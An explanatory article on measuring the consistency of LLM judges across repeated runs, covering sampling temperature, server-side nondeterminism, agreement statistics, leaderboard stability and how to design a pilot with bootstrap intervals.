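# How many repeated runs it takes to establish an AI evaluator's consistency, and what they cost

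## AI evaluators and what consistency means

An AI evaluator is a language model that grades text, usually text written by another language model. Researchers also call it an LLM judge, or a judge. The user gives the judge the material and grading instructions in a prompt, and it returns a verdict, such as a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two candidates. Judges became popular because human grading is slow and expensive and because their verdicts were close to human ones. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. But a judge can give different verdicts on the same material, so anyone who relies on one has to decide how many times to run it, and each repeat costs money and takes time.

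In pairwise judging, the judge compares two responses to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the user asks a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three ways this affects daily life. One assistant repeated a phrase about the money supply three times with small additions. The other explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment, and GPT-4, as the judge, preferred that answer.

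In pointwise judging, the judge sees a single response and gives it a score. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had judges rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. Their sample summary, of an article about Manchester City's interest in a 14-year-old footballer, ends with the garbled claim that he has attracted interest "from Barcelona to Barcelona". It received 3 for coherence, 4 for fluency and 3 for relevance. Pointwise judging scales better than comparing pairs, because ten systems need ten sets of scores but form 45 pairs. But Zheng and colleagues point out that separate scores can miss a subtle difference between two responses.

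Public leaderboards depend on such verdicts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of model ability that includes AA-Briefcase, a test built from simulated office projects. In each comparison, one AI judge drawn from a panel of three models compares two submissions on the quality of their analysis and presentation. Yagubyan (2026) notes in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that developers also use verdicts in training, either to train a reward model, whose scores guide the training of another model, or in place of one. If the verdicts are unstable, the training labels are noisy.

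Safety tests use judges too. On Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, Mythos 5.1 was a "slight regression" from Opus 5 in overall misaligned behavior. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes a version of this test in which an investigator model puts the tested model through simulated scenarios and a separate judge model scores the tested model's behavior on roughly 30 dimensions. Whether a slight difference in scores is real depends partly on how much the judge's scores vary when it scores the same behavior repeatedly.

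### A verdict as a draw from a distribution

An item is a fixed question together with the response, or pair of responses, that the judge assesses. A run is one independent call to the same judge with the same item, prompt and settings. Yagubyan treats a run as a random mapping from these inputs to a verdict. For each item, the judge has some probability of returning each possible verdict, and a run draws one of them. If the probabilities are 80% for A and 20% for B, a single run returns A or B but doesn't reveal those probabilities.

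Sometimes the probabilities are visible without repeated runs. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reads that distribution at the point where the verdict appears, adds up the probability of every token that means yes, and divides by the total for yes and no. The stated verdict leaves this probability out, so a yes at 51% looks the same as a yes at 99%. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, point out that scores usually lose similar information, because the usual practice keeps only the most likely token or one sampled token and discards the rest of the distribution.

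The shortcut works poorly for judges that write out their reasoning first, as many prompts ask them to. By the time such a judge reaches the verdict, according to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), it has already committed itself in prose, and the verdict token merely transcribes the commitment. The probability of verdict A over all possible runs is

P(A) = Σ P(t) × P(A | t),

where t stands for each text the judge might write before its verdict. Token probabilities from one run give P(A | t) for one such text. They leave out how often a different line of reasoning would have led to B. Wang and colleagues measured how much the reasoning narrows the picture. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise distribution on one benchmark was 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it. Repeated runs sample the reasoning and the verdict together, which is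 why they remain the basic tool. Setting the temperature (the control on randomness in the choice of tokens) to zero narrows the distribution but does not reliably shrink it to one verdict.

### Flip rate and pair disagreement

Suppose five runs on one item return the verdicts A, A, B, A, A. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the item's most common verdict. Here that is one run in five, or 20%.

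Pair disagreement is the probability that two independent runs on the same item differ. Five runs make ten pairs. If four runs return A and one returns B, the B differs from each of the four As, so four of the ten pairs disagree, or 40%.

For a judge with two possible verdicts, the chance that two runs disagree can also be calculated as 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A. Using the observed share of 0.8 for p gives 32% rather than 40%. The result is lower because the formula, applied to observed shares, in effect also pairs each run with itself, and a run never disagrees with itself. Counting only pairs of different runs removes that error, so it gives a better estimate when runs are few. If the true probability of A is 0.8, the disagreement rate will settle at 32% over a very long series of runs.

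The two measures are easy to confuse because both are called "flip rate". Yagubyan uses the term for the share of runs outside the majority, while Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, uses it for the share of run pairs that differ. The series A, A, B, A, A would score 20% on Yagubyan's measure and 40% on Ayyagari's.

The confusion can also affect how a result is interpreted. Yagubyan reports an average flip rate of about 14% and concludes that roughly one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun. But a change between two runs is pair disagreement, which is never lower than the flip rate. If every item had two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 13.6%, two runs would differ on 23.5% of items. One in seven is the minimum, and would be correct only if each item were either perfectly stable or an even toss-up.

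Some papers use "consistency" and related terms for measures other than a judge's agreement with itself across identical runs. The "position flip rate" in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) counts verdicts that change when the two responses swap places. Zheng and colleagues use "consistency" for verdicts that stay the same after that swap. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a judge is consistent if its separate scores for two answers favor the same answer as its head-to-head choice.

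### Consistency and correctness

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. If it always prefers the longer response, it will return the wrong verdict on every run of an item where the longer response contains the error. Its flip rate and pair disagreement on that item will both be zero. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, uses the comparison of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

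Norman and colleagues tested 21 real judges and found two that come close to this, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves, but their choices depended heavily on the order of the responses. When every pair appears in both orders, an unbiased judge should pick the first response half the time. Qwen 3 8B differed from that rate by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5.

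More runs don't correct an error of this kind, and majority voting can make it more frequent. A judge that picks the worse response on 80% of its runs will pick it in about 90% of three-run majority votes. Zheng and colleagues found a persistent error when GPT-4 graded mathematics. With their default prompt, the model accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Adding a reference solution to the prompt cut the failures to 3.

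Inconsistency does imply error when an item has only one correct verdict. A judge that returns A four times and B once was wrong at least once, whichever verdict is correct. The flip rate therefore gives a lower bound on the error rate, but not an upper bound.

### Rerunning the judge and regenerating the response

A repeat measures the judge's consistency only if the response stays fixed. Say a judge scores one saved answer five times and returns 7, 7, 8, 7, 7. Now the tested model writes five new answers to the same question, the judge scores each once, and the scores are 7, 4, 8, 7, 5. The wider spread probably has little to do with the judge, since some of the new answers may simply be worse. In general,

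variance of scores = variance in the responses' average scores + average variance of the judge on a fixed response.

Separating the two terms requires scoring at least some of the saved responses more than once. Ayyagari isolated the judge's share of the variation by generating each candidate answer once and storing it, and warns that regenerating the answers, as benchmarks ordinarily do, adds further variation.

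Published repeat counts often refer to how many times the tested model attempts each task. Artificial Analysis lists five repeats for GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, which means the tested model makes five fresh attempts at each of 100 tasks. A judge model then checks each of the 500 attempts against a set of criteria. The five repeats make the tested model's score steadier, but they do not show how often the judge's verdict would change if it checked the same attempt again.

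The order of the responses also has to stay fixed between runs. Yagubyan shuffled it, which is a sensible protection against position bias, but the resulting flip rates may include some of that bias. In the extreme case, a judge that always chose the first response would seem to choose at random, because shuffling changes which response comes first.

### What one run and three runs can show

One run can't show whether a judge is consistent, because there is no other run to compare it with. Three runs on an item provide very little information. A judge that chooses between two verdicts at random with equal probability will return the same verdict all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one time in four. Inconsistency is even harder to detect in judges whose verdicts vary less. The table gives the probability that all runs on an item agree, for a judge with two possible verdicts.

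| Probability of the more likely verdict | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a fair coin) | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

If an item's verdict goes the other way in one run in five, about half of all three-run checks will show no change in the verdict. The table also shows why a count of items "on which the verdict ever changed" rises with the number of runs. Ayyagari, who reports such a count, warns of this rise and says the count can be compared only between studies that used the same number of runs.

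Three runs become much more useful when they cover many items. A coin-tossing judge would be unanimous on about 25 items in 100, and the other 75 would give it away. Haldar and Hockenmaier used three runs per item across whole benchmarks, tried up to ten in early experiments, and found no significant change in their overall measure of self-agreement. That supports three runs for describing a judge's average behavior over hundreds of items. It gives no license to call any particular item stable. (How precisely a given number of runs and items pins down the average is a matter of confidence bounds.)

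### Three questions, three numbers of runs

People who ask how many runs they need may want to know the judge's consistency, its average score, or its settled verdict on an item, which is the verdict that would win a majority in a very long series of runs. The number of runs they need depends on which of these they want to know.

If a judge returns A 95% of the time on an item, one run gives the settled verdict with 95% probability, which may be all the user needs. Measuring the judge's consistency on that item is much harder, because about 60% of ten-run sets will show no disagreement. If the judge instead returns A 52% of the time, a handful of runs will usually show that it is unstable. But a majority vote would need about 1,700 runs to give the settled verdict with 95% probability, and at exactly 50% there is no settled verdict.

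An average score can be steady even when every individual score varies randomly from run to run. Suppose a judge scores 500 fixed responses once each and is equally likely to give each one a 7 or an 8. Each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the average of all 500 has a standard error of 0.5/√500, or about 0.02 points. Additional runs would reduce this already small error, but not the separate uncertainty from the choice of those 500 questions.

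Ayyagari's experiment shows the same effect of averaging on real leaderboards. Over ten complete reruns with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, individual verdicts changed, but the top model and the sets of models in the top three and top five did not. Averaging was not enough to keep the rankings stable with noisier judges from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet line, where the top three or top five differed between roughly half of all pairs of reruns.

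## Why identical runs give different verdicts

### Random sampling

Most judges draw each token at random, and the temperature setting changes the probabilities before the draw. A token with probability p at temperature 1 has, at temperature T, the probability

p^(1/T) / Σ q^(1/T),

where the sum runs over the probabilities q of all the tokens. Suppose a judge returns a bare verdict, and A has 80% and B has 20% at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.5, A rises to 94%, and the chance that two runs disagree falls from 32% to 11%. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token takes all the probability, so every run should return A.

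*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) isolated the effect of sampling by changing only the judge's temperature. The judge scored 30 stored responses five times each at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The standard deviation of an item's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, so sampling produced nearly all of the spread at the two higher temperatures. Norman and colleagues summarize earlier studies with similar results, in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

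Users can't always turn sampling off. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna at a temperature of 1, the only setting available, and set their other language-model judges to 0.

### Krippendorff's alpha and judges that sample

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured how well judges agree with themselves when sampling is on. They ran three openly available models on their own server at a temperature of 0.6, three times per item, and reported the results as Krippendorff's alpha. This is an agreement score that corrects for luck:

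α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the observed disagreement, the average difference between two runs on the same item. D_e is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned to the items at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

The correction matters most when one verdict dominates. Suppose a judge passes 95% of answers, and two of its runs agree on 90% of them. If both runs assigned passes at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. The expected disagreement, D_e, is therefore 9.5%, the observed disagreement, D_o, is 10%, and alpha is about −0.05. If passes and failures were equally common, the same 90% agreement would give an alpha of 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement.

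With two unordered labels, every difference counts as 1, and D_o is the average pair disagreement. With ordered verdicts, bigger gaps can count for more. Haldar and Hockenmaier weighted disagreements this way on MT-Bench, where the judge reads two models' answers in a two-turn conversation and picks a winner or declares a tie. A switch from one model to the other counts for more than a switch from either model to a tie.

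In their other main test, SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. One item pairs an article about a white humpback whale swimming up Australia's east coast with a summary in which scientists report its capture off the Western Isles. The table gives each judge's alpha on the two benchmarks.

| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
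| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

If SummaC's two labels were equally common, an alpha of 0.33 would mean that two runs differ on about a third of items, and an alpha of 0.79 would mean that they differ on about a tenth. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3, the best of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of items. Choosing at random among the three possible verdicts would do so on 11%. Human raters reached an alpha of 0.48 on the same benchmark, so Qwen 3's runs agreed with each other only slightly more than different people did.

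These models are older and fairly small, and sampling doesn't make every judge this inconsistent. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) tested three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash Preview at temperature 1, with a scoring prompt that Khan Academy had refined over several rounds. Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.886 to 0.969 across repeated calls. Sampling can change a verdict only if the judge assigns appreciable probability to other verdicts, and these judges apparently seldom did on this task.

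### Written reasoning

When a judge reasons before giving a verdict, the reasoning mostly determines the verdict. Wang and colleagues found this effect even stronger when GPT-4o chose between two responses than when it scored them one at a time. On the same benchmark, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 without an explanation to 0.002 with one, so any variation between runs had to come from the explanation.

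In that experiment, Wang and colleagues generated each explanation with sampling off, so they showed that an explanation fixes the verdict, but not that a different explanation would have led to a different verdict.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 at temperature zero to compare two models' stored answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Repeating the same setup changed the outcome on 18% to 21% of prompts when the judge reasoned first, and on 2% to 7% when it returned only a label.

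Under Arena-Hard's usual criteria, the label-only prompt dropped not just the reasoning but also the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors. But Yorke found a similar gap under a second set of criteria that never asked for a reference answer, where 19.3% of outcomes changed with reasoning and 2.0% without it. Under the usual criteria, removing the reasoning also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%.

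Other experiments found that reasoning made little difference to consistency or even improved it. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) sampled five scores per item from GPT-4o. With clear criteria and a reference answer, alpha on one benchmark was 0.91 both with and without reasoning. Removing the criteria lowered alpha to 0.82 without reasoning but left it at 0.91 with reasoning. On a second benchmark, with the reference answer removed, alpha was 0.65 without reasoning and 0.87 with it. When Haldar and Hockenmaier asked their judges to think step by step, alpha on SummaC changed by less than 0.02. Two of their three judges were already reasoning models, so this was a weak test for those two.

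Different explanations can also lead to the same verdict. In *CLEV* (2025), a GPT judge marked 100 answers true or false five times each. It never changed a verdict, although its explanations often cited different facts. In *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), one model extracted evidence from a response and another scored the same evidence repeatedly. The variance in scores stayed below 0.2 at every temperature tried. This fits the idea that much of the variation comes from the analysis, but the scores might have been steady on that task even if the evidence had been extracted anew each time.

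Strong evidence indicates that an evaluator's written reasoning determines its verdict within a run. Whether that reasoning makes verdicts less consistent across runs depends on the task, the instructions, and perhaps the temperature.

### Close items

A small disturbance is most likely to change a judge's verdict when the judge has no clear preference between two responses, although the near-tie doesn't itself create any randomness.

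Yorke measured this directly. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and scored it each time on a five-point scale, from −2 (strong preference for one model) to +2 (strong preference for the other). Yorke averaged the two scores and counted a positive average as a win, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. The margin is the average's distance from zero. Yorke took the margin from one run and counted verdict changes between two other runs, so that the same random variation couldn't affect both measurements.

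| Margin in a separate run | Prompts whose outcome changed on a rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Ayyagari found that disagreement was similarly concentrated in ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on an earlier version of Arena-Hard. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs picked at random disagreed about 40% of the time. Few of these comparisons had only one differing verdict, and half split seven to three or closer.

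Neither study establishes that the responses in these unstable items were about equally good. Ayyagari identifies close calls by whether the verdict changed, and Yorke's margin is the judge's own opinion. Yorke points out that a truly ambiguous comparison and a judge that is unstable on that prompt would produce the same pattern.

Missing information may have a similar effect. Ayyagari had judges score the second turn of MT-Bench conversations without showing them the first, so they saw some requests to revise an earlier answer without seeing that answer. Gemini's scores on second turns had a standard deviation of 0.21 across runs, compared with 0.11 for first turns.

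### Numerical differences on shared servers

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but judges that run on commercial servers still vary. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), a single call to the judge at temperature 0 was right 72.5% of the time, and combining eight calls raised that to 77.1%. The outputs must have differed, because combining eight identical ones would not have improved accuracy. The paper names rounding in the hardware as a likely cause but doesn't test it.

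Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds down to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010.

A language model performs an enormous number of such sums. *LLM-42* (2026) explains why their order changes. To save time, a server groups requests from different users into a batch. The size of the batch affects how the graphics processor divides up its sums, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is.

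Nothing in this process has to be random. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, notes that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch. But the user doesn't control which batch a request lands in. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because the seed controls only the random draws, while this variation comes from the arithmetic.

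*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that these tiny differences can change the chosen token when the leading candidates have nearly equal probabilities. A written explanation may run to hundreds of tokens, and once one changes, the rest of the text can change too. This may be why Yorke's judge was so much more consistent when it returned only a label. It would also help reconcile Yorke's result with that of Yamauchi and colleagues, who sampled their scores, since sampling makes even a score without an explanation vary.

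Engineers understand the batching mechanism well, but its role in unstable verdicts from commercial judges is still an inference. Yorke cites a 2024 study by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty that found no variation at temperature zero in judges running on local machines, which suggests that the servers cause the variation. Ayyagari suggests two other possible causes. Some models route each token to a few specialized subnetworks, and the routing can depend on which other requests are being processed. Providers also spread requests across different generations of hardware. Ayyagari could not test any of these explanations, because customers can't see or control how a commercial service handles their requests.

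### Four judges at temperature zero

Ayyagari measured how much variation remains at temperature zero, whatever its cause. Four judges on Google's cloud platform each made ten complete runs over stored answers from ten models. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 (another collection of user requests) compare each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, so the table gives pair disagreement for both. MT-Bench scores answers separately, so its column shows how often two runs differed on which of two models scored higher, or on whether the models tied.

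| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

On Arena-Hard, the noisiest judge disagreed with itself about 40 times as often as the steadiest. The judges differed mainly in how many items were unstable. On those items, two runs of any judge disagreed 34% to 40% of the time.

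Some of Haiku's consistency may come from caching, which lets a provider return a stored reply instead of running the model again. Ayyagari didn't disable it. If every reply had been cached, repeated runs would never have disagreed, so the variation is real, but partial caching could have hidden some of it. The measured disagreement rates are therefore minimums, and a difference between two judges could partly reflect a difference in caching. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits, and Ayyagari can't say whether a larger one would have made it more or less consistent.

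No judge changed its top model in any of its ten runs, and no model went from beating the baseline overall to losing to it. Rankings changed where two models were nearly level. If the gap is small enough, even a very steady judge can rank them arbitrarily. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini gave Llama 4 Maverick a win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B 39.3%, and their order reversed in four of the ten runs. Even Haiku changed its top five on Arena-Hard in at least 36% of rerun pairs, because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

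The choice of prompts mattered more than the judge's inconsistency. Ayyagari estimated how many of the nine neighboring pairs in each Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate statistically. With one run per prompt, variation in the judge alone left three or four pairs unresolved. The limited sample of prompts alone left five to seven unresolved, and adding the judge's variation left at most one more.

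### Steady totals and unsteady items

Yorke's experiment, which compared GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini, shows that a total score can stay nearly the same while individual verdicts change. In three same-day runs of the default setup, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. On average, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between any two of those runs.

The changes mostly canceled out. Between the first two runs, the verdict changed on 105 prompts, 56 in favor of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favor of o3-mini, for a net movement of seven. If each change had gone either way at random, an imbalance of about eight would have been typical. Most of the changes were also small, moving a prompt into or out of a tie. Only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other.

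The 21.2% is more than twice the highest pair disagreement that Ayyagari found on the comparison benchmarks, and several features of Yorke's design may have raised it. Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, so many prompts were close calls. Each outcome combined two verdicts, so a change in either could alter it. The scoring rule also turned a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other into a win, but counting those cases as ties lowered the rate only to 19.3%. Fewer outcomes would probably change in a comparison of two models of very different ability.

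Even a change of about one point can alter a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke scored the same three runs with Arena-Hard's method and compared the results with its published judgments of 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, then 7th, then 11th, because several models ranked near it were within about two points.

### When one run is enough

One run is usually enough to compare two models that are far apart, provided the benchmark has hundreds of items. Ayyagari checked 15 comparisons between models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro against the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 14 had the same result in all ten runs, and the exception was a pair of Llama models 0.3 points apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a noisier judge, was consistent on 12. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the four judges to rank itself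 above the open model Qwen3-235B, and it did so in every run.

Ayyagari considers a difference of less than three percentage points on Arena-Hard too small to claim that one model is better. That threshold depends on the number of prompts and on how closely matched the models are. Most of the uncertainty comes from the prompts, so rerunning the judge would show whether the order is repeatable, but not whether it would hold on new prompts.

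One run is enough for an individual item when the evaluator's preference is strong, but when the preference is weak, the verdict from one run is close to arbitrary. This matters when each verdict has its own consequences, for example as a training label or as a reason to flag a response for safety review, because an unlucky verdict isn't averaged out over other items. Repeated votes can help, and Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times to find out how many are needed.

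A single run can give users some idea of how stable a verdict is. In Yorke's experiment, the margins from one run of the judge in both orders predicted fairly well which outcomes would change in other runs. Outcomes with a strong preference in both orders changed about 5% of the time, while ties changed more than 40% of the time.

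## Measuring consistency in a pilot

A pilot is a small trial in which the judge scores a sample of items more than once before the full evaluation begins. It estimates how often the judge gives the same item different scores. Published rates are a poor substitute because they vary widely with the judge and the material, as they did among Ayyagari's four judges.

### Running the pilot

The first step is to draw items at random from the material the judge will score in the full evaluation. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of public-sector tasks in German, GPT-4o mini judged 200 sampled instances from each task, ten times each. As a stress test, Yagubyan instead picked pairs of answers that were both good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A pilot like that will probably overstate the disagreement in an evaluation where many answers differ clearly in quality. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026),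 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a convenience sample, the first 20 solutions that GPT-5 had written to a space-mission design problem, so the result may not hold for other models' solutions.

The judge's whole configuration then has to stay fixed. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes in the configuration the model version, the exact instructions, the sampling settings, the rule for ending a reply, the serving system and the program that extracts the verdict. Rewriting the prompt after the pilot creates a new judge, which needs its own pilot. If a pairwise pilot shows the responses in both orders, each order counts as a separate item.

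Each run must be a separate request that contains no earlier verdict. Five verdicts in a single reply are not five runs, because the first verdict is already in the text when the model writes the second.

Replies without a usable verdict stay in the data. Feng and colleagues count an invalid output as a verdict of its own, alongside the first candidate, the second candidate and a tie. For an item with k runs, of which n_v returned verdict v, the pair disagreement is

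d = 1 − Σ n_v(n_v − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

If five runs return A three times, B once and an invalid reply once, d is 1 − 6/20, or 70%. The pilot's main result is the average of d over all items.

The last step is to put an interval around that average with a bootstrap. A computer randomly draws as many items as the pilot had, with replacement, keeps all the runs of each item together, and recalculates the average. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

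The bootstrap should resample whole items, because runs on the same item resemble one another and resampling single runs would make the interval far too narrow. Yagubyan made 50 runs on each of 29 questions. The average flip rate for GPT-4o mini was 13.3%, with a bootstrap interval from 7.7% to 19.4%. Treating the 1,450 runs as unrelated would give an interval from about 11.5% to 15%. Likewise, if a pilot includes several responses to the same question, the bootstrap should resample whole questions.

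An interval that holds the items fixed shows only how much the result might vary if the judge scored the same items again. Feng and colleagues used 50 items to compare how strongly two judges react to rewording of the prompt, and estimated a difference of −0.0125. With the items fixed, the interval ran from −0.0207 to −0.0044, which excludes zero. When they resampled the items, it ran from −0.0256 to 0.0005, which includes zero. The difference was therefore clear on those 50 items, but the evidence was not quite strong enough to expect it on others.

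### Why more runs don't raise self-agreement

Extra runs make the estimate of a judge's consistency more precise without changing the consistency itself. The first and second runs are as likely to differ as the ninth and tenth. Ten runs give 45 pairs to average, compared with one pair from two runs, but the expected value is the same.

That is why Haldar and Hockenmaier saw no significant change with up to ten runs and could keep three. SummaC's test set has 5,212 summaries, so even two runs per summary would have measured the average disagreement to within about one percentage point. Three runs are not always as informative as ten, however. With 20 summaries, the extra runs would have helped more, though adding summaries would have helped most.

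Some other measures, including the flip rate, do change with the number of runs. The flip rate changes because the most common verdict in a short series depends partly on luck. A judge that tosses a fair coin has a true flip rate of 50%, but its average measured rate is 25% with three runs, 31% with five, 38% with ten and 44% with fifty. Pair disagreement is the safer measure for a pilot because it averages 50% for this judge at every number of runs.

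This effect may be visible in the results of Norman and colleagues, who ran the older judges five times per item and the frontier judges three times. Their "self-consistency" is the average share of runs that match the majority, so using fewer runs raises it. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5, with five runs, had a slightly higher Krippendorff's alpha than GPT-5.4, with three (0.935 against 0.932), but a lower self-consistency (0.961 against 0.965). Differences in how the two judges distribute their verdicts could also explain why the two measures rank them differently.

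Unanimity also depends on the number of runs, and with numerical scores it doesn't show how much the scores vary. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models score each response three times from 0 to 100, and a response counts as consistent only if all three scores are identical. That rule treats scores of 70, 70 and 71 the same as scores of 20, 70 and 95. For numerical scores, it is useful to report the typical standard deviation within an item as well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which uses a judge to score how misaligned a model's answers are, reports both measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in all three runs on 94% of items, and the standard deviation within an item averaged 0.09.

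### One item that never changes

Sometimes the question is about a single item, such as a response that a safety team will block if the judge flags it. Suppose that the judge flags it every time. If each run has probability p of returning some other verdict, the chance that n runs all return the flag is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less, which requires

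n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 10%, this is −2.996 / −0.105, or 28.4, so it takes 29 identical runs. Solving the formula for p gives the highest rate of other verdicts still possible after a given number of identical runs.

| Identical runs | Upper bound on the rate of other verdicts |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

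After five identical runs on an item, the judge could still give the other verdict nearly half the time. After ten, it could still do so in about one run in four. For a long series of n identical runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of differing verdicts is approximately 3/n.

The formula assumes that the user named the verdict in advance. If either five flags or five passes would count as stable, a judge that decides by coin toss has a 6.25% chance of looking stable, rather than 3.1%. One remedy is to take the verdict from the first run and count only the runs after it. With ten or more runs, naming the verdict in advance makes a negligible difference.

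The bound also works less well for screening many items. An item whose verdict changes on 10% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 29 runs without a change, so about five of every 100 such items will pass.

If one of 29 runs gives a contrary verdict, the upper bound on the rate of contrary verdicts rises from just under 10% to about 15%. Keeping the bound below 10% despite one contrary verdict takes 46 runs.

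The same formula can bound a judge's average disagreement over many items, with far fewer calls per item. If two runs agree on all of 59 randomly chosen items, the average pair disagreement is below 5% with 95% confidence. This takes 118 calls and covers the whole population of items, but it doesn't certify any individual item. Certifying one item takes 59 calls on that item, and the result doesn't apply to the others. The formula is also the right choice whenever a pilot finds no disagreement, because bootstrapping a sample of zeros gives an interval from zero to zero.

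### Many items or many runs

A pilot with 600 calls could run 300 items twice each or six items 100 times each. Suppose two runs on the same item disagree at an average rate of 0.2, and the true disagreement rate has a standard deviation of 0.18 across items.

With two runs, each item contributes a 0 or a 1, depending on whether the runs differ. The variance of each result is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Over 300 items, the standard error of the average is √(0.16/300), or about 0.023.

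With 100 runs, each item's rate is almost exact, but there are only six items. The differences between items give a standard error of 0.18/√6, or about 0.073, and the noise in each item's rate raises it to about 0.075. A rough 95% interval would run from 0.05 to 0.35, compared with 0.155 to 0.245 for the 300 items. Even that interval is too narrow, because it rests on only six items.

In general, the squared standard error is

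(variance between items + average noise variance within an item) / number of items.

Adding items reduces both parts of the noise, while adding runs reduces only the part within items. The table applies this formula to other ways of dividing the 600 calls between items and runs, for a judge with two possible verdicts.

| Items | Runs per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 0.023 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.022 |
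| 120 | 5 | 0.023 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.027 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.036 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.075 |

Two to five runs work about equally well here. Three is slightly better than the rest because it yields three pairs per item for only one more call than two runs. If new items are expensive, for example because another model must write long responses for the judge, five runs on 120 items may be better. A single run on 600 items cannot measure consistency because it produces no pairs.

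Yagubyan's pilot is toward the end of this range with many runs on few questions. About 7% of the squared standard error of its average flip rate came from the limited number of runs, and nearly all the rest came from the small number of questions. Unlimited runs on the same 29 questions would have narrowed the interval by only about 4%, whereas using four times as many questions would have halved it.

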